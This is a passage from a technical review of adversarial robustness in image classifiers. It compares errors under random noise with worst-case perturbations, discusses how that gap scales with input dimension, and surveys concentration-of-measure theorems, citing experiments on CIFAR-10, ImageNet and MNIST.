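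An attack that computes only one gradient could plausibly miss by that much. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) compared several attacks on a ResNet-32 network for CIFAR-10. A one-step attack of length 0.5 changed the label of 56% of pictures, and doubling the length raised this to only 63%. PGD with 20 steps succeeded on 99.9% within a length of 0.5. So for over a third of the pictures, a single step of length 1 failed even though PGD found an error within 0.5. Sutton and colleagues also tried only lengths spaced about 0.02 apart, so their method overestimates the distance for any picture closer to the boundary than that.

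The subspace measurements are also evidence against curvature as the main cause on CIFAR-10. At m = n/100, Fawzi and colleagues tested perturbations about ten times as long as the worst case, the same range as in this experiment. If the boundary curved towards the picture enough to cause the 40% failure rate, their ratio would have been about 0.8, but they measured 1.10. This is not decisive because they used a different network, but it seems more likely that the search for the worst case missed a nearer error.

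Fashion-MNIST departs from the flat model in the opposite direction. Because n is only 784, the model predicts that about one draw in 400 will cause an error at ten times the attack's length, so 2,000 draws should cause at least one error for nearly every picture. They did so for 57% of pictures. The attack may have missed nearer errors, but that can't explain the shortfall, because the flat model would then predict even more errors under noise. Around many of these pictures, the errors must fill less space than a half-space would, as they do when the boundary curves away from the picture. But at five times the attack's length, the same networks failed far more often than a flat boundary allows, so a single kind of curvature can't explain both results.

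These large discrepancies are compatible with the good agreement that Ford and colleagues reported, because the two groups compared different quantities. A 1.6-fold error in the distance would look modest on Ford and colleagues' plots. In the experiment by Sutton and colleagues, the same error changes the failure rate more than a thousandfold, because the probability of crossing a distant plane falls steeply with distance. The half-space model can therefore estimate the distance to the nearest error reasonably well but predict very poorly how often moderate noise will cause one.

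The attacks on CIFAR-10 can also be used to check how many input values the networks use. For noise limited separately at each input value, the flat-boundary gap depends on the sum of the absolute entries of w, the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. Dividing the average total change in an attack by its average ℓ2 length gives an estimate of this sum. The estimate is between 31 and 35 for every pair of classes, or about 0.6√n, compared with 0.8√n for a typical random direction. A sum this large requires changes to at least about 1,000 of the 3,072 values, so the networks depend on enough values for a large gap, although Sutton and colleagues describe the attacks as focused on just a few pixels.

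### Between uniform noise and an attack

A successful attack proves that an error exists in one direction, but errors may be rare in the directions around it. Rossolini measures this by adding a controlled bias to random noise. Let v be the attack's direction, as a vector of length 1, and r the attack's length. The procedure draws

ξ = κv + z, where z holds n independent standard normal numbers,

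and rescales ξ to length r. The share of such perturbations that cause an error, estimated from 256 draws per picture, is the directional perturbation risk. With κ = 0 the noise is uniform over all directions, and as κ grows it closes in on the attack. The cosine of the angle between the noise and the attack averages about κ/√(n + κ²), so the bias takes over only when κ is comparable to √n, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

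To compare attacks, Rossolini uses a reference value of κ equal to the fourth root of n, about 7 on CIFAR-10 and 19 on ImageNet. The comparison includes a new attack, the directional noisy attack. At each step, it averages the gradient over several noisy perturbations around its current direction. It is designed to find broad regions of errors, even if it succeeds on fewer pictures. These are the results for the ResNet-32 network on CIFAR-10, with attacks of ℓ2 length up to 0.5. The last column is the smallest κ at which the average risk reaches 25%.

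| Attack | Pictures on which the attack succeeds | Average risk at κ ≈ 7 | κ needed for 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 99.9% | 6.3% | 18 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 97.4% | 8.8% | 15 |
| One gradient step | 56.4% | 16% | 12 |
| Directional noisy attack | 87.4% | 25% | 7 |

PGD, the most successful attack, finds the directions that are least typical of those around them. The one-step attack succeeds on far fewer pictures, but noise that leans towards its direction causes errors more than twice as often as noise that leans towards PGD's. If the boundary near each picture were a single plane, the gradient would point the same way everywhere and both attacks would choose the same direction. Their different choices are therefore a sign that trained networks depart from the flat model, even within a distance of 0.5 from the picture.

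The risk also rises with the attack's length. If the boundary is flat and at distance d, and an attack of length r is aimed straight at it, half of the biased perturbations cause errors once κ reaches about √n × d/r, provided r is many times d. On ImageNet, this happens at the reference value of κ only if the attack is about 20 times as long as the distance to the boundary. On the CIFAR-10 network, doubling the length to 1.0 raised the measured risk from 6.3% to 10.8% for PGD and from 25% to 43% for the directional noisy attack.

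According to Rossolini, an attack is informative about ordinary noise when its direction still causes errors at low κ. To find how low κ must be, the study ranks the images by their risk at each κ and compares that ranking with the one under uniform noise. The correlation is still strong at κ = 2 but has weakened by κ = 10. The reference value of κ lies where the correlation is still fairly high but begins to fall quickly.

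Rossolini is too generous in calling the risk at the reference value statistically plausible. Before rescaling, the component of uniform noise along v has a standard deviation of 1, and the reference value shifts that component by 7 standard deviations on CIFAR-10 and 19 on ImageNet. The chance that unbiased noise has such a large component in the direction of the attack is about one in a trillion on CIFAR-10 and far smaller on ImageNet. The measure can help to rank pictures or compare attacks, but a risk of 25% at the reference value does not mean that unbiased noise of the same length causes errors anywhere near 25% of the time.

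A direct search with uniform noise confirms that those errors are rare. Rossolini drew up to 700,000 perturbations per picture for a ResNet-50 network, and they still caused errors on far fewer pictures than attacks of the same ℓ∞ size did, except at large sizes. Extra draws help little when the decision boundary is flat. On ImageNet, the noise must then be about 118 times as long as the worst-case distance to cause one error in 2,000 draws, and still about 83 times as long to cause one in 700,000.

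The network's confidence may help to identify pictures that fail under noise. At κ = 5, most high-risk pictures were ones the network had labelled with low confidence, and confidently labelled pictures had risks near zero. At κ = 20, the high risks spread to more confident predictions on ResNet-50 but much less on ViT-B, and at κ = 50 they included many confident predictions. A worst-case attack, however, can succeed even on pictures that the network labels with great confidence.

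## How the gap changes with input dimension

The claim that high-dimensional inputs make neural networks fragile can mean that the ratio of noise tolerance to worst-case distance grows with the input dimension n, that the worst-case distance itself shrinks, or that merely enlarging the images makes a network more vulnerable. If the decision boundary is flat, geometry guarantees only the growing ratio, and only in the ℓ2 norm. The rest depends on the classifier's weights and on how one measures the size of a perturbation.

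### What happens when a picture gets larger

Suppose we enlarge every picture by copying each pixel into a b × b block. The input dimension n grows by a factor of b², but the pictures contain no new information. Take a two-class linear classifier for the original pictures, and consider two ways to choose weights for the enlarged ones. One is to divide each original weight equally among the copies of its pixel, which gives every picture the same score as before. The other is to draw all the weights at random and scale them so that scores keep their typical size, as developers do when they initialize a network.

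| Quantity | Divided weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noise scale σ that the classifier tolerates | b times as large | unchanged |
| Length of that noise | b² times as large | b times as large |
| Worst-case distance, ℓ2 norm | b times as large | unchanged |
| Worst-case distance, ℓ∞ norm | unchanged | 1/b as large |
| Noise length divided by worst-case ℓ2 distance | b times as large | b times as large |

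The ratio in the last row grows as √n in both columns. With divided weights, it grows because the classifier averages out more of the noise. An attacker must still change each pixel by the same amount, so the perturbation is longer only because there are more pixels. With random weights, the attacker can exploit each weight separately and needs a smaller change per pixel.

An ℓ2 distance that stays constant while pictures grow therefore means a smaller change to each pixel. For this reason, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, let the ℓ2 budget grow with the picture:

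ε₂ = ε∞ × √n.

Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels multiplies both the perturbation budget and the image's L2 norm by eight, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image.

If the noise and the attack are both limited in how much they can change each input value, the ratio does not necessarily grow with input dimension, because it depends on how many of those values the classifier uses.

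### Gradients before and after training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied which of these patterns neural networks follow. Their starting point is that a small perturbation raises the loss by roughly the change to each input value times the matching entry of the gradient, added up over all the values. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε moves every value by ε in the harmful direction, so no terms cancel:

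increase in loss ≈ ε × ‖∇ₓL‖₁.

Here ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the gradient's ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For an ℓ2 budget, the gradient's ℓ2 norm replaces it.

Developers usually initialize a neuron's weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals stay the same size from layer to layer. If a neuron takes in all n pixel values, each weight is about 1/√n in size, and the absolute values of its n weights add up to about √n. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* predicted growth in proportion to n because it treated the typical size of a weight as fixed.

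The same result holds for deep networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A random walk backwards through the network starts at an output and moves at each step to a randomly chosen input of the current neuron, until it reaches a pixel value. With the standard initial weights, the average squared derivative of the output with respect to a pixel value is, up to a constant, the probability that the walk ends there. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the number of layers or neurons, so the ℓ2 norm of the output's gradient does not depend on n. If every pixel value is equally likely, each derivative is about 1/√n in size and the ℓ1 norm is about √n.

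This matches the column for random weights. A fixed ℓ2 budget does about the same damage at any image size, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues find growing vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks only because they let the budget grow with √n. Their theorems cover fully connected and convolutional networks but not residual connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. A large gradient does not guarantee that an error is nearby, because rescaling all the weights changes the gradient of the loss without changing any predicted label.

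To test whether the pattern persists after training, researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained a separate convolutional network for each combination of image size and adversarial training strength, keeping the number of parameters the same. Their attack changed each value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of one brightness step.

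After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √n, and networks for larger images were more vulnerable, although their accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the growth disappeared. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was essentially the same at every image size.

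Gradients were also larger on test images than on training images, by a margin that grew as √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training data, networks' gradients may revert to what they were like before training.

If the first layer connects every pixel to every neuron, the initial randomness in its weights could survive training. Copies of a pixel always have the same value during training, so their weights receive the same updates. The initial random differences between those weights therefore remain, unless the developer also penalises large weights. These differences have no effect on a normal enlarged picture, where the copies are equal, but an attacker can exploit them by changing the copies separately. The argument is only suggestive for convolutional layers, because they reuse their weights at many positions.

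### The signal can grow too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to explanations based on dimension. As the input dimension n grows, an attacker can add up more small changes, but the classifier also adds up more evidence from the image. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, both sums grow in proportion to n and their ratio stays constant.

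They tested this by training linear support vector machines, which separate classes with a flat boundary and a wide margin on either side, to tell handwritten threes from sevens at 28 × 28 and 200 × 200 pixels. They made the larger pictures by interpolation and added a little noise to both sets. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of clean test pictures. To raise the error rate to 99%, they needed a perturbation of ℓ2 length 4.6 on the small pictures and 31 on the large ones. Both work out to about 0.16 per pixel, with a difference of about 6%, even though n had grown more than fiftyfold. This matches the prediction in the column for divided weights.

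Another of their examples has no adversarial perturbations in any meaningful sense. Each picture is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and plain black or plain white on the right. The support vector machine learns to ignore the left half. To reach its boundary, an attacker must turn the entire right half mid-grey, which is a change of length 35, and a person could not tell which class the resulting picture belonged to. The ratio of noise tolerance to worst-case distance is still about √n, or 100. By the half-space formula, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, a 1% error rate would require noise with a standard deviation about 15 times the whole range from black to white. A classifier can therefore have a large ratio and excellent worst-case robustness.

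In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels. They proved that every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to perturbations of ℓ2 length ε with a given probability if and only if every classifier for digits b times as wide is vulnerable to perturbations of length bε with the same probability. Averaging each block of copied pixels shrinks any perturbation to at most 1/b of its length. Applying a robust small-digit classifier to the averaged image therefore gives a large-digit classifier that withstands perturbations b times as long, which are the same size per pixel.

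Ordinary training did not produce such classifiers. The networks for larger digits differed only in their fully connected layer, but they were far more vulnerable, as measured by the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. With adversarial training, the tolerated length doubled when the digits grew from 28 to 56 pixels per side and doubled again when they grew to 112, as the theorem allows. Shafahi and colleagues therefore attribute the fragility of the ordinary networks to the training process.

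These experiments are consistent with each other. Support vector machines and adversarially trained networks can keep their tolerance per pixel as images grow, while ordinarily trained convolutional networks lose it. Tanay and Griffin are therefore right that high dimension alone does not make a classifier fragile, even though standard networks do become more fragile as images grow, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found. The loss that Shafahi and colleagues measured is worse than random initial weights would predict, because with random weights the ℓ2 distance stays the same as images grow. Ordinary training seems to have made the dependence on size steeper in their experiment.

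A comparison between datasets also suggests that dimension is not the main cause. Images of digits at 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 input values and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, yet Shafahi and colleagues found the photographs much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute the difference to the photographs' greater complexity.

### Photographs at several resolutions

Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that smaller versions lack and that copying pixels cannot add. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, merged their labels into 12 classes, and made smaller versions. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way as it had for the enlarged pictures. But adversarial training achieved a better trade-off on the full-size photographs than on the reduced ones, so the extra detail was useful.

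Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran a larger experiment of this kind. They reduced three sets of colour images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks, covering four designs and four training or defence methods. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per input value that a gradient attack needed to succeed on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly. Among the most robust networks at each size, this figure fell between 64 and 400 pixels by about sixfold on food photographs and by more than twentyfold on a task of identifying which image generator made a picture.

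The mean squared change is the squared ℓ2 length divided by n, and n grows 39-fold as images go from 64 to 400 pixels on a side. The mean squared change would therefore fall 39-fold if the ℓ2 distance stayed constant, and would not fall if the tolerated change per value stayed constant. The table converts the results for ResNet-50 into ℓ2 lengths.

| Task and training | Fall in mean squared change | ℓ2 length at 64 pixels | ℓ2 length at 400 pixels |
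|---|---|---|---|
| Food, ordinary | 8-fold | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food, adversarial | 6-fold | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| Image generators, ordinary | 132-fold | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Image generators, adversarial | 235-fold | 0.80 | 0.32 |

On the food photographs, the ℓ2 length of the worst-case perturbation grew with input dimension for all 16 combinations of network design and method, though by less than the ℓ2 length of the picture itself. On the generator task, it shrank for seven combinations, all using ResNet-50 or the smaller MobileNet, and grew for every combination using the other two designs. Whether the worst-case distance shrinks with dimension therefore depends on the norm, the task and the network, even within one experiment.

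Image generators may leave traces in fine detail that shrinking the picture removes, so the networks for different picture sizes may rely on different cues. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger where the cues are weak, but leave open whether it comes from geometry and the data or from the design of the networks. Adversarial training prevented the decline in tolerance per value on enlarged digits, but not here.

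### Networks that nobody has trained

Several theorems show that even networks with random weights have small worst-case perturbations for almost any input. For an input x with n values, the perturbation's length is on the order of ‖x‖/√n, which is the root-mean-square size of those values. As a fraction of ‖x‖, this is about 1.8% for CIFAR-10 and 0.26% for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, up to a constant factor that the theorems don't specify.

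Daniely and Mehalel (2026) trace the history of these results in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. In 2020, Daniely and Schacham proved the first, up to logarithmic factors, for fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues greatly relaxed the condition on layer widths in 2021, and Montanari and Wu removed it in 2023. For convolutional networks, an earlier result showed only that adversarial perturbations exist, at a larger distance than optimal, and gave no way to find them.

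Daniely and Mehalel study random convolutional networks that give one of two labels, depending on whether the output is positive or negative. They prove that a single gradient step whose length is of the optimal order changes the label with probability at least 95%. A simplified version of the proof, which follows the gradient continuously, has three steps.

1. With high probability, the output at x is no larger than some constant a, in either direction.
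2. The gradient of the output at x has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length never falls below 2C/3.

Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output must change sign. These constants don't depend on n, so the distance stays fixed while the length of the picture grows as √n.

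The third step means that the network is nearly linear close to x, as in the half-space model. It shows this only for distances similar to the worst-case distance, not for the region where noisy pictures lie, about √n times further out. The theorem also requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how much wider each layer can be than the last, and smooth neurons, which excludes ReLU.

Daniely and Mehalel note that this distance is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear classifier tolerates changes of that order. A network therefore has a nearby boundary before it learns anything, and no flaw in the training data or method is needed to create one. But a random network's labels are arbitrary, so changing one is not an error in the usual sense. The theorems also do not cover trained weights, and the experiments on enlarged digits show that adversarial training can restore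 the lost tolerance. The theorems are better evidence about where the fragility could start than about why ordinary training fails to remove it.

### Comparison with the best possible classifier

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares a network's worst-case distance with that of an optimal classifier. Its simplest example has n training points in n dimensions, each with its own label and with coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. With high probability, all the points are at least about √(2n) apart. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training point therefore tolerates any change to a training point of up to half that distance, which is about 39 when n = 3,072.

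They then consider a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other label at each training point. With high probability, a change whose length is bounded by a constant independent of n makes the network mislabel one of these points. The network's worst-case distance is therefore only on the order of 1/√n of the best possible.

The output for a given label has to be zero at the other n − 1 training points. A linear output can do this only if it responds solely to the part of the input that is perpendicular to all of those points. The label's own training point has length about √n, but its perpendicular part has length only about 1. The network ignores everything else that distinguishes the point, which Gao and colleagues call feature compression. An attacker therefore needs to change only the small part that the network uses.

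The same paper proves a similar result for 2ⁿ points with only two labels, where each point is a random mixture of n values of +1 or −1 and the label is the last of those values. So the contrast does not depend on giving every training point its own label.

In the first example, the nearest-point classifier tolerates random noise of length on the order of n and worst-case perturbations of length on the order of √n. The network tolerates random noise of length on the order of √n and worst-case perturbations of constant length. The ratio is about √n for both, although the nearest-point classifier is far more robust. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gap between random and worst-case perturbations cannot explain why neural networks are fragile. Tanay and Griffin's black and white half-pictures support this conclusion, because they have a ratio of 100 even though the worst-case distance is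 large.

The theorems do not fully support calling feature compression "the root cause." A linear network must rely on the small perpendicular part to produce exact outputs at n unrelated points. But pictures of real objects share features within a class, so a network can label them correctly without fitting unrelated points exactly. The extension to nonlinear networks assumes that each output is nearly linear around the input, and the √n disadvantage follows from treating the gradients and the differences between classes as independent random vectors.

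### Regions of confident answers

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a different role for dimension. They consider the region of inputs that a network assigns to a given class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They argue that if this region has many more dimensions than the set of natural cat pictures, it fills so much of the input space that every picture must lie close to it.

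To sample the region, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in "cat" until it exceeds 90%. They repeat this from many starting images and compute the participation ratio of the results,

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),

where the λs are the variances of the samples along n perpendicular directions. The ratio is n if the samples vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary along only one.

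For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean pictures and 0% under attack, the participation ratio of the network's regions was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Natural pictures of one class scored about 10. In their opening illustration, Salvatore and colleagues compare the 3,060 with about 20 for natural pictures, but the 20 comes from a different measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. The network's regions scored at least 500 on that measure.

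Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions tended to be more accurate under attack, and pictures tended to lie farther from those regions. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had a far higher dimension than the set of natural pictures.

The sampling method makes these results hard to interpret. Uniform noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is 3,072 before the search begins, and a typical noise image lies 16 units from the centre of the pixel range. If the search moves only one or two units to reach a confident answer, the samples are still almost pure noise and their ratio stays high, whatever the shape of the region. On a more robust network, the search probably has to move further and add more structure to the image, which would lower the ratio. The correlation across the 18 networks could then arise because both quantities depend on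 how far a gradient search has to move.

A control experiment leaves this possibility open. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, Salvatore and colleagues measured the regions for a string of random letters and for phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom". All had participation ratios above 135,000 out of 150,528, with no detectable difference between meaningful and meaningless text. CLIP may give huge regions to any text, but samples that had kept most of their initial noise would produce the same result. Starting the searches from photographs would help distinguish the two explanations.

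A region can also have high dimension but little volume. A network's confidence changes continuously, so an image with confidence above 90% has neighbours above 90% in every direction. The region of such images therefore has all n dimensions in the ordinary geometric sense, whether the network is robust or fragile. So does the set of pictures that people recognise as cats, since faint noise in any direction leaves a cat recognisable. The participation ratio measures how evenly samples spread, so points drawn from a ball of radius 0.001 would score 3,072 despite the ball's tiny volume.

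Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to distance with a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid of dimension k, placed at random in the pixel range. The average squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

(n − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. When k = n, the first term disappears. But if R is close to zero, the second term is n/6, the same as the average squared distance between two random points. High dimension brings the region close only if its radii are large too.

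They chose radii that give the full-dimensional ellipsoid roughly the estimated volume of a real network's region. The squared distance was then about 50, so the distance was about 7. In Rossolini's experiments on another CIFAR-10 network, PGD found an error within a distance of 0.5 for almost every picture. The ellipsoid model therefore falls well short of explaining how close real errors are.

Generating uniform noise images and measuring the fraction that the network confidently labels "cat" would estimate the volume of the confident "cat" region without any search. Regions for different classes can't overlap at 90% confidence, so with ten classes, each region can take up at most a tenth of the space on average. Even if a region were large, its volume wouldn't show how close it comes to photographs, which occupy a tiny and very untypical part of the space.

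## Theorems that derive nearby errors from error rates

In trained networks, errors under noise and nearby errors tend to occur together, but measurements can't show that they must. Several theorems derive nearby errors from the error rate without assuming anything about the classifier. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions almost every point lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. If a classifier's errors form such a set, most points have an error nearby.

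### Noisy copies of one image

Ford and colleagues apply this idea to the noisy copies of a single image x₀. If noise of scale σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within

−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell published in a 1975 paper. For a random noisy copy x, an error set E of any shape and any distance ε ≥ 0,

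P[d(x, E) ≤ ε] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

Setting the right-hand side to one half gives the upper limit on the median distance to the nearest error. If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within a distance of 0.23, and at least 99% have one within 0.47.

The limit is the same expression as the half-space formula, which gives the distance from the clean image to a flat boundary. Here it is an upper limit on the median distance from the noisy copies to a boundary of any shape.

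Ford and colleagues compare the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the problem of enclosing a field of a given area with as little fence as possible. The best shape is a circle, which also gains the least area if the owner moves the fence out by a metre all round. With Gaussian noise, probability replaces area, and a half-space gains the least when it expands, compared with other sets of the same probability.

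One way to see why is to start with a sphere, where a round cap gains the least area of any region of the same size when expanded by a fixed distance. Suppose we pick a random point on a sphere of radius σ√N in N dimensions and keep only n of its coordinates. As N grows, these behave like n independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, which is Gaussian noise. A half-space in the n kept coordinates corresponds to a cap on the sphere, so it also grows the least.

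If the errors fill a half-space, the median noisy copy is as far from them as the clean image is, because noise moves half of the copies towards the boundary and half away from it. If the same total error rate is split equally between two opposite half-spaces, the median copy is closer to the errors than the clean image is. For a total error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, each plane is 0.26 from the clean image, but the median copy is 0.19 from the nearer plane.

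### Five networks compared with the limit

Ford and colleagues compared their five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with this ceiling. For each test image, they drew 1,000 noisy copies, ran PGD for 200 steps from each copy and took the median distance to the errors it found. They describe the results as already close to optimal. If so, rearranging a network's errors would barely increase this distance, and a large increase would require fewer errors in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distance, mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

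The ceiling does not depend on the attack, so if PGD missed nearer errors, the networks are further below the ceiling than the plots show.

As with a flat boundary, large distances require extremely low error rates. At σ = 0.6, half of the noisy copies can be more than 5 units from an error only if the error rate is below 10⁻¹⁵. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.1, and it still had an error rate of at least 0.1% on about 40% of test images. For each of those images, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.31 units of an error.

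### Why the clean image is different

The theorem does not cover the clean image x₀, which is at the centre of the cloud, where practically none of the noisy copies fall. It can therefore be much closer to an error, or much farther from one, than they are. Ford and colleagues conclude only that errors in noise logically imply small adversarial perturbations of noisy images.

Suppose a network correctly labels every point within a distance of 5.71 from the clean image x₀ and mislabels every point further away. With σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, about 1% of the noisy copies land outside this ball. The nearest error is 5.71 from x₀, whereas the half-space formula predicts 0.23. The theorem still holds because the median noisy copy is just inside the ball's surface, 0.17 from an error.

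An error set further from x₀ than this one would contain fewer than 1% of the copies. Without further assumptions, a 1% error rate therefore guarantees only that there is an error within 5.7 of the clean image, slightly more than the typical length of the noise.

Measuring the error rate at several noise scales would reveal this arrangement. At σ = 0.097, fewer than one copy in a million would be an error, and at σ = 0.11 practically all of them would be. With a flat boundary, the rate would rise only from 0.8% to 1.7% over the same range.

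The clean image can also be much closer to an error than the noise error rate suggests. Suppose the only errors fill a ball of radius 0.01 right beside x₀. Noise almost never lands there, so μ is practically zero, but an attacker needs only a tiny change. Even if the ball had radius 1 and touched the image, fewer than one noisy copy in 10^1,600 would land in it. Sutton and colleagues call a classifier deterministically unstable but probabilistically stable when it has nearby errors that noise hardly ever hits.

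The adversarially trained MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues released departs from the half-space formula in the same direction as the large-ball example. Ford and colleagues tested this network. Attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 succeeded on only about 11% of pictures, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 lowered its accuracy to 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to threshold its input, so a small change to a nearly black or nearly white pixel has no effect, while heavy noise pushes many pixels past the threshold.

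For an error rate of 21.8% at σ = 0.3, the half-space formula predicts an error at an ℓ2 distance of 0.23. A perturbation that short changes every pixel by less than 0.3, so the attacks allowed it, but they found no error on most pictures. The comparison is rough because the error rate is an average over pictures.

### The extra assumption

Extending the result to the clean image requires assuming that the errors do not surround it. It is enough that the error set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex error set lies entirely on the far side of the plane that passes through the nearest error and is perpendicular to the shortest path from x₀. It therefore contains no more noisy copies than the half-space on that side. If d is the worst-case distance, then μ is at most Φ(−d/σ), so d is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

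The argument also works if the errors form several convex pieces, because some piece must account for at least the average share of the error rate. If each of the 999 wrong labels on ImageNet had one convex region, a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 would still imply an error within 0.43 of the clean image. Keeping every error 5.7 away from it, as in the large-ball example, would take more than 10^700 pieces.

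Convexity does not justify the opposite inference, from a low error rate under noise to a large distance to the nearest error, because a tiny ball of errors is also convex. That inference requires the errors to fill at least a half-space beyond the nearest one, which rules out small pockets. Measurements of trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet support both assumptions only approximately.

### From noisy copies to whole datasets

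If the distribution of ordinary images itself had concentration of measure, the same argument would apply to clean images, using the network's ordinary test errors instead of its errors in noise. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved the first result of this kind, for data spread evenly over a sphere, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody then gave a version for any distribution, which Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, restate as follows. Let α be the share of ordinary images that a classifier gets wrong. The share that has an error within ε is at least

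h(α, ε) = the smallest share of images that can lie within ε of a set containing at least a share α of them.

This is true almost by definition, so the theorem's usefulness depends on the value of h. For Gaussian data, the isoperimetric inequality gives h exactly, and a small error rate means that most points can be misclassified after a perturbation much smaller than their own norm. For photographs, nobody knows the distribution well enough to calculate h.

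*Limitations of adversarial robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) covers a broader family of distributions, in which each class satisfies the W₂ transportation-cost inequality. Gaussian distributions satisfy it, but images of digits may not, according to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023). Even so, in an experiment on MNIST, robustness dropped suddenly as the perturbations grew.

### A limit for images from a generator

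Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid modelling photographs directly. They assume that images come from a generator, a function that turns k independent standard normal numbers into a picture. The generator must be smooth: in the simplest case, moving its input by a distance t changes the picture by at most L × t, for some constant L. If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the pictures, the share whose label changes within a distance η is at least

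1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η²/(2L²)).

The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the generator's input, then uses the generator's smoothness to convert distance between inputs into distance between pictures. For η = 2L, the formula gives 1 − 1.25 × 0.135, so at least 83% of pictures are within 2L of a picture with a different label.

Whether 2L is small compared with a picture's length depends on k, and not directly on the number of pixels. Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures so that their typical length is about √k. If L is 1, then 2L is a fifth of that length when k = 100 and a fiftieth when k = 10,000.

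To see how close networks come to the limit, they trained generators with k = 100 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table shows how large a change is enough for a quarter of the pictures, as a percentage of the typical length of a generator input or picture. The "limit" columns give the largest value the theorem allows for any classifier.

| What changes | SVHN limit | SVHN, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10 limit | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
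|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator input | 1.6% | 0.66% | 1.6% | 0.30% | 0.36% |
| Picture, staying within the generator's range | 36% | 3.1% | 10% | 0.59% | 0.83% |
| Picture, any change | 36% | 1.4% | 10% | 0.02% | 0.20% |

The networks' robustness is within a factor of about two to five of the limit when changes are measured on the generator's input. For unrestricted changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, the limit is 500 times the robustness of the ordinary network and 50 times that of the adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore leaves most of these networks' fragility unexplained. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that the limit for pictures is too high because their estimate of the generator's smoothness is conservative.

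They also show that any classifier can be modified so that its tolerance of arbitrary changes is at least half its tolerance of changes within the generator's range. The modified classifier first replaces each input with the nearest picture that the generator can produce, which leaves its labels on generated pictures unchanged.

This theorem is about changes of label, which are not necessarily errors. If a smooth generator can produce both cats and trucks, it also produces pictures in between, and even a perfect classifier has to switch labels somewhere among them. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision resists small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large k.

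### A limit that depends on density

Shafahi and colleagues make no assumption about how images arise, but their result depends on how densely the images are packed. They treat pictures as points in a cube, with each value between 0 and 1. Take a class whose label covers no more than half of the cube, and let U be the highest probability density of that class, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. With probability at least

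1 − U × exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

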